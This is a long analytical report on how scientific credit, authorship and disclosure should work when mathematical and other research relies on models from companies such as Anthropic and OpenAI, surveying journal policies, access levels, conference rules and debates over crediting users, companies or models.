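# Credit, authorship and disclosure when research depends on a commercial AI company's model or data

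## How scientific credit works and what a company-owned model adds to it

In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced a theorem connected with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. An employee had asked a research version of Claude to prove the conjecture. The model failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, as Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Two of the company's mathematicians checked the argument, and two outside specialists examined the paper. Anyone can read the proof, but Anthropic did not release the model that found it.

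It is unclear who should get credit for this theorem and what a paper about it should tell readers about the model. The candidates for credit include the employee who made the request, the mathematicians who checked the answer, the company, the model, and the number theorists whose decades of work the model drew on. The same questions arise in other fields, for example when a psychologist runs experiments on a company's chatbot or a social scientist needs a platform's data.

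People have responded in four broad ways to research that depends on a company's model. Some treat the model as a tool and credit whoever used it. Others credit the company that built the model, or the model itself. Others credit the earlier human work behind the output. And some object to the dependence, because they think researchers need a justification for basing a result on a model that others cannot use.

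In this report, the *provider* is the company that owns a model and decides who may use it and how. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour. Anyone can download, keep and run the weights of an *open-weight model*. A *closed model*'s weights are not public, so researchers can use it only through its provider. An *unreleased model* is a closed model that only the provider's staff and chosen partners can use. *Access conditions* are the terms on which researchers got a model or data: the price, any gift, any permission or restriction, and any right the provider has to review the work.

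### Five ways of giving credit

*Authorship* is a place on the author line. It gives credit for the work, and it also makes a person answerable if the work turns out to be wrong. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) wrote the definition that medical journals use, and in ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* an author is someone who meets four criteria:

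1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. final approval of the version for publication;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

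An author must meet all four criteria, and a paper must list everyone who does. If a colleague meets the first criterion, the team may not exclude them by never showing them the draft. Raising money, general supervision or language editing alone does not qualify someone as an author. It therefore seems that a company that only supplies a model has about as much claim to authorship as a funder, while an employee of that company who designs the study, interprets the output and helps write the paper has the same claim as any other researcher who does that work.

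Two ICMJE rules become awkward when the work happens inside a provider. When collaborators cannot agree on who qualifies as an author, ICMJE sends the dispute to the institution where they did the work, not to the journal's editor. If they found a theorem at Anthropic, Anthropic would be judging a dispute in which it has a stake. ICMJE also allows a paper to carry a group name, but the corresponding author (the person who deals with the journal) must identify the members who take credit and responsibility. In May 2026 OpenAI released a paper on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The author line reads only "OpenAI", as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). The closest precedent Fortnow gives is the Higgs boson paper signed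 "ATLAS Collaboration", but that paper names its nearly three thousand authors at the end.

An author line gives no hint of who did what. A *contribution statement* fills that gap. Many publishers use a standard vocabulary for it, the Contributor Role Taxonomy or CRediT, which became a US national standard in 2022, according to NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)* (NISO is the American body for information standards). It has 14 roles, and NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* define them roughly as follows:

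- **Planning:** conceptualization (the ideas and aims), methodology (the design of the methods) and supervision.
- **Doing the work:** investigation (running the experiments or collecting the evidence), formal analysis (applying statistics, mathematics or computation to the data), software, data curation, and validation (verifying that the results can be reproduced).
- **Providing and organising:** resources, funding acquisition and project administration.
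- **Presenting:** writing the original draft, reviewing and editing, and visualization.

CRediT's "Resources" role covers the supply of materials, instruments, computing and other analysis tools, so it fits a provider that lends a model. NISO warns that the taxonomy is not designed to determine authorship. In the August case, the staff could claim validation and some of the writing, but the software did most of what would otherwise count as formal analysis. CRediT has no category for the software's work because it describes the contributions of individuals.

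*Acknowledgement* is thanks for help that falls short of authorship. It can also alert readers to a *competing interest*, a tie such as money or free access that could influence a researcher's judgement or appear to. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and Dekoninck, 2026) presents a system that uses language models to work on open mathematical problems. The researchers thank Google for free credits to run its Gemini models and report an unrestricted gift from Google Ireland to their university, ETH Zurich. In a separate statement, they explain that Schmitt led the team and built the overall architecture, Gehrunger co-developed the software library, and Dekoninck did most of the writing. Readers can therefore see who is responsible for which parts of the work and which company helped pay for it.

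*Citation* credits the earlier work on which a paper builds. AI makes this difficult because a model can reproduce an idea without naming its *source work*, the earlier human work the idea came from. Companies can credit source work well or badly. In Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, the mathematician James Maynard said that Anthropic's August post was restrained and gave "due credit to various previous works", contrasting it with AI's tendency to present people's results as its own.

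*Priority* is recognition for reaching a result first. Mathematicians and computer scientists usually settle it by the date on a public preprint, which works less well when everybody has the same AI assistant. Scientific American described two groups that reached overlapping results with help from the same AI. Ananth and Sahai submitted their paper at 10:35 one morning, and Ragavan submitted his three hours and 18 minutes later, about two weeks after the idea first formed. Ananth was not surprised, because anyone can use ChatGPT. The two groups have since discussed merging the papers.

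An author can separate these forms of credit within a page. *An Exposition of OpenAI's Planar Hot Spots Theorem* (2026) explains OpenAI's proof about where the hottest and coldest points of a flat insulated plate end up. The author thanks colleagues by name, including one who obtained a review of the manuscript from Claude. In a separate AI disclosure, the author credits OpenAI with the theorem, the main arguments and the structure of the proof, and says that ChatGPT helped with the exposition, calculations and proof checking. The author also lists the parts that go beyond the original proof and claims no independent proof of the theorem. Readers can therefore distinguish OpenAI's role as the source of the result from its role as the maker of a tool.

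### What journals require of authors who use AI

The rules agree on the main points: no AI system may be an author, humans are responsible for everything in the paper, and authors must disclose substantial use of AI.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, took this position early. COPE (2023) argued that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for a paper and, because it is not a legal entity, cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. Authors must state in their methods section which tool they used and how, and they are liable for what it produced. The American Mathematical Society adopted the statement as its own policy in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, so it covers mathematics, where many of the hardest recent cases have arisen. However, COPE's reasons all concern the software. A company is a legal entity that can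 own copyright, sign a licence and declare an interest, and the statement leaves open whether one may be listed as an author.

ICMJE gave AI its own section in its January 2026 revision (ICMJE, 2026). Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors may not list or cite an AI system as an author, and they must disclose "which tool was used, and for what purpose." Because AI tools may use material without attribution, authors must find and cite the proper sources. They should report help with writing in the acknowledgements, and AI use in data collection, analysis or figures in the methods. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* adds that editors may in some circumstances treat nondisclosure as misconduct.

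On the same page, ICMJE says it is not acceptable to reference AI-generated material as the primary source. This is sensible for a medical paper, since a chatbot's summary of a drug trial is no substitute for the trial. But the rule fits the new mathematics badly. The primary source for OpenAI's hot spots theorem is AI-generated material, and an author who refused to cite it would have to hide where the theorem came from. The editors who wrote the rule evidently had in mind a model that repeats knowledge rather than one that produces it. Mathematics journals do not have to follow ICMJE.

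Large publishers go into more detail. Elsevier revised its *Generative AI policies for journals* in the summer of 2026, and Zhang (2026) summarised the changes for authors in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*. The policy distinguishes between using AI to prepare the manuscript and using it in the research. For the manuscript, authors add a declaration that names the tool and states its purpose and the extent of their oversight, but they don't need to mention spelling and grammar checks. Where AI is part of the research method, authors must describe it "in a reproducible manner", including the model's name, version and developer where applicable.

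*Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sorts uses of AI into green, amber and red. Polishing language and cleaning data are green. Amber uses, such as suggesting a method or finding patterns in data, may shape interpretation and need human verification and disclosure. Red uses are forbidden, and include making an AI system an author, presenting its hypotheses or conclusions as human work, and using a language model for a paper's core reasoning without disclosing it. The publisher's guidance page, *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, gives the usual reason for the authorship rule, that a tool cannot be held accountable.

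The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, updated its AI policy in August 2026 and still holds authors responsible for the accuracy of all content, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). Its unusually specific disclosure rule, as summarised by RheumNow, requires authors to give the software's name, version number and manufacturer and the dates on which they used it. The dates are useful because a provider can alter or withdraw a model while the product keeps its name.

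### What the rules leave out

These rules govern what authors do with AI. They have very little to do with who owns the model, who else can use it, or on what terms the authors got it. Springer Nature classifies uses by level of risk, "not by tool type", so a model that anyone can download and a model kept inside one company get the same colour if authors use them for the same task.

An outside mathematician might get free early access to an unreleased model on condition that the provider can read the paper before submission. If the mathematician then writes that they used "Claude, research version, developed by Anthropic" to find the main argument, and that they checked every step, the disclosure would satisfy ICMJE's rule on AI and COPE's statement. It would arguably also satisfy Elsevier's request for a name, a version and a developer, although a description can hardly be reproducible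 if readers can't run the model. Readers would not learn that the model was unavailable, that access was free, or that the provider had seen the paper first. The rules on AI would not lead the author to disclose the free access, but general rules on competing interests might, if the author thought of it as a financial tie.

Elsevier comes closest to dealing with access. *Generative AI policies for journals* requires authors to read the tool's terms and conditions and make sure that they give the provider no right to train on unpublished material and do not restrict the use of outputs in a way that could block publication. Authors must check these access conditions but need not disclose them to readers.

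ICMJE has rules about companies that control what researchers need. It says its January 2026 revision added a section on authors' access to data and changed the guidance on sponsor agreements and academic freedom. Those sections are separate from the one on AI, where ICMJE asks authors to name the tool and say what they used it for.

Critics of the current disclosure rules have mostly focused on the author and the output rather than the terms of access to the model. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, notes that editorial policies commonly cover whether, where and how authors used a model, but objects that these disclosures do not show whether the authors can understand and defend their own claims. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, reviewed the policies of 11 major publishers, found little guidance on how to word a disclosure,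 and built a form to help authors write one. Both criticisms seem fair to the rules as written, but an author could address them fully without mentioning the terms of access.

### Levels of access, and what an outsider can check

Researchers depend on providers to very different degrees. The table runs from the least dependence to the most.

| Access | Who can run the model | What an outsider can check about the model's part |
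|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Anyone with suitable hardware | How the same weights respond to the same prompts, now or years later; not what was in the training data, unless the developer publishes it |
| Paid public access | Anyone who pays and accepts the provider's terms | Whether the same prompts give similar output, for as long as the provider keeps that version running |
| Free credits | The same public, with the price waived for some researchers | The same, at the outsider's own expense; the gift is visible only if the authors declare it |
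| Early access | Outsiders whom the provider picks, before release | Nothing directly until release, and after that only if the released version is the one the authors used |
| Unreleased model run by the provider's staff | The provider's staff | The published output; for the prompts, the failed attempts and the human help, an outsider has only the company's account |
| Employment at the provider | The employee, with whatever models the employer allows | The published output, and whatever else the employer lets the researcher disclose |

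How much this matters depends on what the paper claims. A reader with the full proof of a theorem can check it without using the model, and a program can verify every step if it is a *formal proof*, written in a language such as Lean. The reader does need access to the model to find out whether it did what the authors say it did, how often it fails at such tasks, and whose ideas it used. If the claim is about the model itself, for example that a chatbot shows a certain bias in a psychological test, a reader who cannot run the model cannot check the central finding.

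Some of this remains unclear even with public access. Akiyama (2026), in *Nonexistence of a Strongly Regular Graph with Parameters (266,45,0,9)*, proved that a certain highly symmetrical network cannot exist, and calls the project human-directed but led by language models. The disclosure names the models used at each stage: GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 for the initial mathematics, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the initial Lean code, and GPT-6 Astra for shortening the proof and removing its large external certificates. This is far more detail than any of the journal rules requires, but Akiyama cautions that these attributions describe the workflow and do not assign individual lemmas to particular models. The theorem's correctness depends on the proof checker, not on any model's account of its own reasoning.

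Free access is common enough that declaring it should be routine. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions a programme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of the company's best ChatGPT models. Their results can be checked just as well as a paying customer's, but their tie to the provider is different.

A single result can also involve two levels of access. In February 2026 members of Lean Zulip (2026), a forum for users of the Lean language, discussed a physics preprint whose key formula came from two OpenAI models. GPT-5.2 Pro, which was publicly available, conjectured the formula, and a new internal model proved it. The physicists then checked the solution by hand. Outsiders could try to repeat the first step but not the second, because they could not use the internal model. One forum member complained that the preprint did not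 explain how that model worked.

When a model is unreleased, outsiders have to work from whatever the company publishes. For the ten results of summer 2026, OpenAI reported that an internal model produced the arguments, that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and that the model then formalized the results in Lean. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) is based on a manuscript dated 1 August and the public proof files as they stood on 2 August. From those, the auditors could ask which arguments reviewers had reconstructed and which steps they had accepted from the literature. This question mattered because, in an earlier exercise called First Proof, OpenAI had at first thought one of its attempts was likely to be correct, then reassessed it after experts criticized it.

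OpenAI's next release, in October 2026, was much larger, with hundreds of manuscripts. Several came with Lean proofs, but most did not, and no journal had reviewed any of them when *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined the collection. The project's scoreboard tracks which results have formal proofs, whether the formal statement matches the advertised theorem, and which manuscripts depend on other OpenAI manuscripts. It also records the closest earlier work that a manuscript failed to cite. Outsiders can therefore identify some of the missing credit just by comparing the manuscripts with the literature, though a close resemblance does not prove that the model took the idea from the earlier work.

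Researchers employed by the provider have the most access to its model, but the provider also has the most say in their work. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude for months and released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reported that it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper that a person could read. Within a day, volunteers from the Lean community had certified that the code proves the hypothesis as their shared library states it, and they needed only the files from Anthropic to do so. The timing of the announcement was less independent of the company. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, and Alpöge messaged its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about "my ability to announce", according to the Associated Press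 article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). The announcement came the day after the shares began trading.

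## The case for treating the model as a tool and crediting its users

The simplest view of credit is that AI has not changed very much. Scientists have always used instruments, and the people who use the instrument sign the paper. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever takes credit for a result must also answer for it if it turns out to be wrong.
2. Only people can answer for a result. A model has no reputation to lose, and nobody can discipline it or make it retract a paper.
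3. So a model cannot take credit as an author.
4. The people who used the model chose the question, judged the output and put their names to it.
5. So the credit goes to them, as it would to a biologist who used a microscope or a mathematician who used a computer algebra system (a program that manipulates formulas).

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) defends the first three steps for AI tools that can carry out research independently. Pennock argues that these agents do not qualify as authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute, and that people should not call them scientists either. In Pennock's view, scientists who use the agents have a duty to oversee them carefully, disclose accurately what they contributed, and answer questions and concerns from other scientists and the public.

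COPE and ICMJE exclude AI authors for much the same reason, so this part of the argument is mostly uncontroversial. But ruling out the model doesn't show that the user has earned the credit. There might be theorems for which nobody deserves much credit, just as nobody deserves credit for winning a lottery. A defender of the tool view therefore needs to show that the comparison with instruments is sound.

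A computer algebra system can finish in seconds a calculation that would take a person years, and nobody thinks its maker should co-sign the paper. So the share of the labour that a machine does cannot settle authorship, and in this respect the comparison with a language model holds up well. The comparison is weaker on the question of who had the idea. Someone who uses a computer algebra system to factor a polynomial has already worked out that factoring it would help, but a person who asks a language model to prove a conjecture may have no idea what would help, in which case the strategy comes from the model.

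Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, sees no good reason to let a model prove "Lemma 3.2" but not "Theorem A". Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris who uses language models a lot, gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads the argument critically without treating their agreement as a vote. This looks like skilled use of an instrument. However, Idrissi's remark is about what mathematicians may use a model for, not who deserves credit, and a mathematician who gets a lemma from a model has still supplied the theorem.

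### Fortnow's rule for released models

In May 2026, after OpenAI's unit distance paper, Fortnow proposed a rule in Computational Complexity. Under this rule, someone outside OpenAI who uses a released model to answer an open mathematical question should disclose what the model did but need not add OpenAI as a co-author, even if a single prompt was enough, because the model "becomes a tool when released". OpenAI's own paper came from an internal model, and for that paper Fortnow would list everyone who worked on the model.

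The rule is easy to apply, and it avoids the absurd result of listing much of OpenAI's staff as authors on every paper that relies on ChatGPT. But it is odd that release should make the difference. The weights, the prompt and the proof could all be identical the day before release and the day after, so it is hard to see why the people who built the model would have done enough to be authors before release but not after.

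Perhaps the best defence is that release changes who the user is. Before release, the company's staff choose the problem, run the model and check the answer, while afterwards someone outside the company can do all of this. That would be a reason to name the staff who prompted the model and checked the proof as authors on the unit distance paper, but it would not explain why Fortnow wants to list everyone who worked on the model.

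It also means that release is only a proxy, and sometimes a poor one. An outside mathematician with early access to an unreleased model does everything that a paying customer will do a month later, but under Fortnow's wording of the rule, the model is not yet a tool. The February 2026 physics preprint is a harder case, because a public OpenAI model conjectured the formula and an internal one proved it. The rule would make OpenAI a toolmaker for the conjecture and a co-author for the proof. It seems better to ask directly who guided the work and who answers for it.

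Even if the model is treated as a tool, it can be hard to say which user should get the credit. One reader of Fortnow's post compared the single prompt to a computer simulation, where the author is the person who runs it. Another replied that, according to OpenAI's paper, an AI had written the prompt as well. Fortnow says that someone who built an AI mathematician that read papers and wrote its own without any prompting would be the author of those papers. He leaves open the case of someone who just tells an ordinary AI agent to prove theorems. On the tool view, the resulting paper presumably belongs to whoever typed the instruction, though anyone could have typed it, and the person who did may not know what the theorem is about.

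### The student who forwarded the emails

Fortnow's post also contains a thought experiment. You are writing a paper with a student by email, and you put in equal effort, so you will both be authors. Then you discover that the student was mostly feeding your emails to ChatGPT and sending you its responses. Fortnow thinks the student should be removed as an author, but that it would feel strange to publish the paper as your work alone.

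Most people will probably agree that the student deserves no credit. The student typed the prompts but added nothing to the professor's emails or the model's replies, so "credit the user" cannot mean "credit whoever typed the prompts". The professor never touched the model and thought the student was answering, but asked the questions, judged the answers and built on them, which is what the user of an instrument does.

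This makes the single-prompt case harder. If the problem came from a published list, the solver, like the student, forwarded someone else's question to ChatGPT and passed on the reply. Yet Fortnow would let the solver sign the paper and remove the student's name. The solver discloses the model's role, which the student hid, but disclosure is a matter of honesty and adds nothing to the mathematics. The professor would hardly have offered co-authorship if the student had admitted everything at the start. Unlike the student, the solver also picks the problem and takes responsibility for the answer, but that is a rather thin basis for authorship if the solver can't follow the proof.

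Fortnow's unease about the sole-authored paper also seems right. Half of the thinking came from ChatGPT, and the professor should not get twice the credit just because the other contributor was software. If the model cannot be credited for its half and the professor didn't earn that credit, a defender of the tool view has to accept that nobody gets it.

### The Leiden Declaration

On 2 June 2026, mathematicians published a version of the tool view in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which makes recommendations to mathematicians, their organisations, governments and AI companies. A working group of 16 drafted it in the eight months after a conference at Leiden University's Lorentz Center, attended by about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. Rodrigo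 Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, told Scientific American (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*) that no other writing process had involved so much debate for such a short text. The International Mathematical Union, the main worldwide body for mathematics, endorsed the Declaration, and its website lists 2,616 signatories.

Three of its clauses bear on authorship. Credit and responsibility belong to "humans within the mathematical community", and mathematicians should not give either to automated systems. The human authors alone are responsible for the correctness of the arguments and for complete and accurate citations, whatever automated techniques they used. Papers should also include a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section, which covers language models along with proof assistants and other mathematical software, and so plainly treats a chatbot as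 a tool.

The working group's clause on authorship departs from the tool view in one respect, because it says that AI may obscure, but does not replace, "the collective human labor behind a result". This suggests that the user is not the only person with a claim to credit. It is unclear whether the phrase "within the mathematical community" includes an OpenAI engineer who helped train the model but has never proved a theorem.

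The Leiden Declaration is not binding, and its working group asks professional organisations to write the rules. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee, welcomed it in Scientific American as a starting point for decisions.

### How much credit the user has earned

Crediting the users leaves open how much credit they should get. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, imagines an AI system that produces a new theorem after hundreds or thousands of prompts, and asks who contributed what. In this example, a person chose the problem, designed the prompts, guided the exploration and selected the final argument, but the system wrote the mathematical text.

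Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University of China, takes the strictest position in *Evaluating mathematical merit*. Guo treats AI as a tool and says that anyone judging a paper as a human contribution should subtract every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. The human then gets credit for what only the human supplied: choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or reformulation, creating concepts, organising a theory, and taking responsibility for the mathematics.

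This rule handles the case of the professor and the student well, because it doesn't count ChatGPT's half of the paper. Someone who solved a problem with a single prompt would get credit for choosing the problem and vouching for the answer, but little else. But the rule is hard on people who don't use AI. A mathematician who spent a year proving a lemma would get no credit for it if ChatGPT could also prove it. The value of that year's work would depend on which models a few companies happened to have released by the time someone judged the paper.

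Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the conclusions of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry who met in October. They disagree with Guo on this point. They want to value the expertise that people gain from independent proofs and partial progress, including where AI-generated work overlaps with it. But they accept that mathematicians will have to stop placing primary value on the first proof of a result, particularly where AI tools can supply the argument with relatively little work. They would give more credit for work such as turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into mathematics that people can read.

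Choosing the problem may also be a bigger contribution than it seems. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that mathematicians used to be able to avoid debating which results were valuable, because a theorem's difficulty more or less established its significance. Now that machines can produce proofs on demand, he argues, mathematicians have to decide openly which questions are worth asking. Braverman thinks AI can help them explore but "cannot decide what matters to *us*". This is a good argument for crediting someone who had a reason to ask the question, but a weak one for crediting someone who ran a model through a list of open problems and published whatever came out.

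The comparison with instruments also creates obligations. In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts describes people who write such papers as machine operators who did different work from a traditional mathematician, and less of it. Huiberts argues that a paper which relies on a language model needs a proper methods section, because nobody can learn about the planets without learning about their telescope. A note that GPT-6 Pro proved three of the lemmas assigns credit but does not describe a method. Researchers who want the credit an astronomer gets should therefore expect to describe their instrument too.

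### An author who cannot explain the proof

The tool view is weakest when the author does not understand the result. Unlike a microscopist, who can describe what is on the slide, someone who asked a model for a proof may be unable to explain why any step is true.

Taking responsibility for a proof could mean accepting the blame if it is wrong, or it could mean being able to answer questions about it and repair it. When people wrote their own proofs, there was little need to distinguish these, because anyone who could write a proof could usually discuss it. Now a model can write the proof, and the person who signs it may be unable to explain it. Anybody can accept the blame by signing, and there is hardly any blame to risk if a computer has checked a formal proof. If accepting the blame were enough, anyone with a subscription to the model could qualify as an author. Defenders of the tool view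 therefore need the more demanding meaning, and they then have to say that some correct papers have no qualified author.

The mathematicians at the Harvard summit chose the demanding meaning. Unless a paper clearly divides the roles, Harvard CMSA wants its authors to understand it collectively "at a granular level" and take responsibility for its claims. No formal or AI-based check relieves them of this. Researchers often sign papers that they only partly understand, which is usually fine because a co-author understands the rest. If the rest came from a model, there may be no author who understands it.

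### How institutions test for understanding

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, rewrote its rules for 2027. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee writes that AI tools now let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. The committee expected that such authors could not answer basic questions at the conference, so its 99 members voted for the new rules, which they describe as experiments.

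STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human, named and fully responsible for the paper's contents. Nobody may appear on more than five submissions, and all submissions are public. Authors must disclose any substantive use of AI and submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with slides and editing, but a visible human author must give the talk, which should reflect the authors' own understanding. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

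STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, despite the limit of five papers per person. It had about 800 in each of the two previous years, and the committee had thought 1,200 to 1,600 reasonable to expect for 2027. The limit may have kept the total from rising further, but it doesn't prevent a rise in the number of people submitting.

The video is a better idea, but it is a weaker test than it sounds. The committee was worried about authors who cannot answer questions, and nobody can question a recording. The video also requires only one author to understand the paper, however many others have signed it. Fortnow is more optimistic in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He expects the video to show that at least one author understands the work and to make things somewhat harder for people who generate papers from a few prompts. He thinks reviewers could easily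 spot a script written by AI, and that faking the whole video would cost too much for now.

Fortnow also worries that the videos will count against non-native English speakers, and hopes that reviewers will concentrate on the paper. The instructions make this worry more serious because, although reviewers do not have to watch the video, they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's assurance that it is still mainly evaluating the paper.

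Hiring committees, unlike conferences, can question an author at a blackboard. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that departments should consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. The faculty also recommend testing how thoroughly the candidate understands those works, for example with a chalk talk or more mathematical interviews.

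Fortnow thinks departments "could do worse" than follow this, mostly because the other evidence has become so poor. Theory papers list their authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what. Authors may word their AI disclosures carefully, or misleadingly, once they know that employers will read them. Many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated. He also asks whether departments are rewarding good prompting and access to the more expensive models. A chalk talk would help with the concern about prompting, since a candidate has to know the mathematics to get through it. It would not help with unequal access, because a candidate whose university pays for the best model may well arrive with three better theorems and understand all of them.

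Interviews take a lot of time, so some researchers have tried to automate the questioning. Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026), in *greCAPTCHA*, built a system that uses a manuscript and an author's statement of what they contributed to generate a supervised exam for that author. The exam is meant to measure whether the author has the knowledge and reasoning to critically assess the content behind their own contributions. In a study with 31 researchers, the automated scores predicted which papers the participants had written with an AUC of 0.90, meaning that a paper a participant had written would score higher than one they had not about 90% of the time. That is encouraging for a prototype, although the participants wanted important changes before anyone put it into real use. But it is easier to tell an author from someone unfamiliar with the paper than from someone who had a model write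 it and then studied it for a month. That person might well score like an author.

Other reviewers have stopped waiting for a test and signed the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*. They decline to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated, because they have less reason to assume that the claims reflect the authors' judgement. They admit that prose is an imperfect signal. It seems especially poor for mathematics, where an author might understand every line of a proof and still want help with the English.

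A deeper problem is that a person could pass all of these tests on a paper they had bought. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, warned that a group could train an algorithm to find important mathematical questions, feed them in bulk to AI solvers, and turn the few successes into research papers. Paper mills, which sell fake papers to scientists, already account for at least 2% of submissions across the sciences, according to a study Dolores-Cuenca cites. Giovanni Mongardi replied, in a comment that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted on Mastodon, that nobody can claim authorship of any result in a world where AI proves results. Everyone condemns a person who buys a finished paper, even if the buyer then rewrites it and learns what is in it. Mongardi sees no way to distinguish buying a paper this way from giving a known question to a language model, understanding the answer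 and writing it up.

A defender of the tool view can answer that someone who buys a paper deceives readers about where it came from, unlike an author who discloses the model's role. That difference matters, but a buyer who openly named the seller would still not be the author, because the seller wrote the paper. To avoid the same conclusion about a language model, the defender has to argue that the company selling access to it is like a microscope maker rather than a ghostwriter.

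## The case for crediting the company or the model

If a company that sells access to a model is more like a ghostwriter than a microscope maker, then someone other than the user has earned credit for the paper, but it is less clear who. The author could be the company or the employees who built and ran the model, or the model could count as the discoverer regardless of who signs the paper. These claims need separate arguments, though people often treat them as one. Someone can believe that a model discovered a theorem and still want only humans listed as authors, or believe that OpenAI's staff deserve credit without thinking that a corporation can be the author of a proof.

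### The paper signed "OpenAI"

All three claims came up in May 2026 over the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. A carefully scaled square grid of n points has only slightly more than n pairs at unit distance, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, its proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

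Very few people seem to have been involved in finding the proof. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem, and its staff were testing it on a collection of Erdős's questions. William Gasarch named three of them in Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026): Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. Nine outside mathematicians wrote a companion paper. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

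When a reader asked about the author line, Gasarch replied that perhaps Chen, Sellke and Sawhney should have been authors. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, disagreed in the comments, and Gasarch deferred to him. Bubeck called the result "truly an openai-wide achievement" and thought it inappropriate to single out "humans at the end of the funnel", because so much goes into creating a model that can produce such a proof.

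Bubeck has a good argument against naming only those three. Verifying a proof is valuable, but it doesn't usually make someone its author, and even the prompt was AI-generated. However, if hundreds of people deserve credit, the natural response is to list them all, and OpenAI didn't name anyone. Some of Gasarch's and Fortnow's readers called this deceptive marketing ahead of a share sale. Whatever OpenAI's motives, a paper signed only by the company advertises the company and gives readers no particular person to question.

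Listing a company alongside human authors is also awkward. OpenAI's proof gave no explicit value for δ. Alon and colleagues extracted a value of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ from their simplified version, and Will Sawin of Princeton soon raised it to 0.014. Mathematicians often merge papers when one quickly improves on another. Fortnow did not expect a merger here, and wrote in Computational Complexity that he would have no idea how to handle the authorship beyond listing Sawin and OpenAI. Listing them that way would give one mathematician the same billing as a company with thousands of employees.

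Mathematicians have nevertheless got used to citing the company. *Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane* (2026) lists "OpenAI" as the author of the May paper, and *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026) does the same for a September preprint proving that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart match. The second paper's acknowledgements also credit Claude with help on the observation that connects OpenAI's argument to the new problem, the write-up and the Lean formalization, but mention Anthropic only in brackets after the model's name. OpenAI is thus treated as the author of what its internal model proved and Anthropic as the manufacturer of a tool, which is consistent with Fortnow's rule.

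### How far the comparison with ATLAS goes

Fortnow agreed with Bubeck about the May paper and compared it with the Higgs boson paper from the ATLAS Collaboration. ATLAS runs one of the large detectors at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The comparison is reasonable in that the person who makes the final plot of a new particle depends on years of work by people who designed magnets, wrote software and kept the detector running. Physicists decided that many of those people should be authors too, even if they did not work on the plot.

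They arrived at this by making rules. The mathematician Michael Harris draws on Peter Galison's history of these rules in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, published in Silicon Reckoner. In 1988, a collaboration at Stanford decided that all its physicists would be authors on its physics papers, and that its engineers would also be authors on the first one. It published this policy several years before it measured anything. In 1994, the DØ experiment at Fermilab required its authors to spend twelve hours a week on a range of tasks for the experiment.

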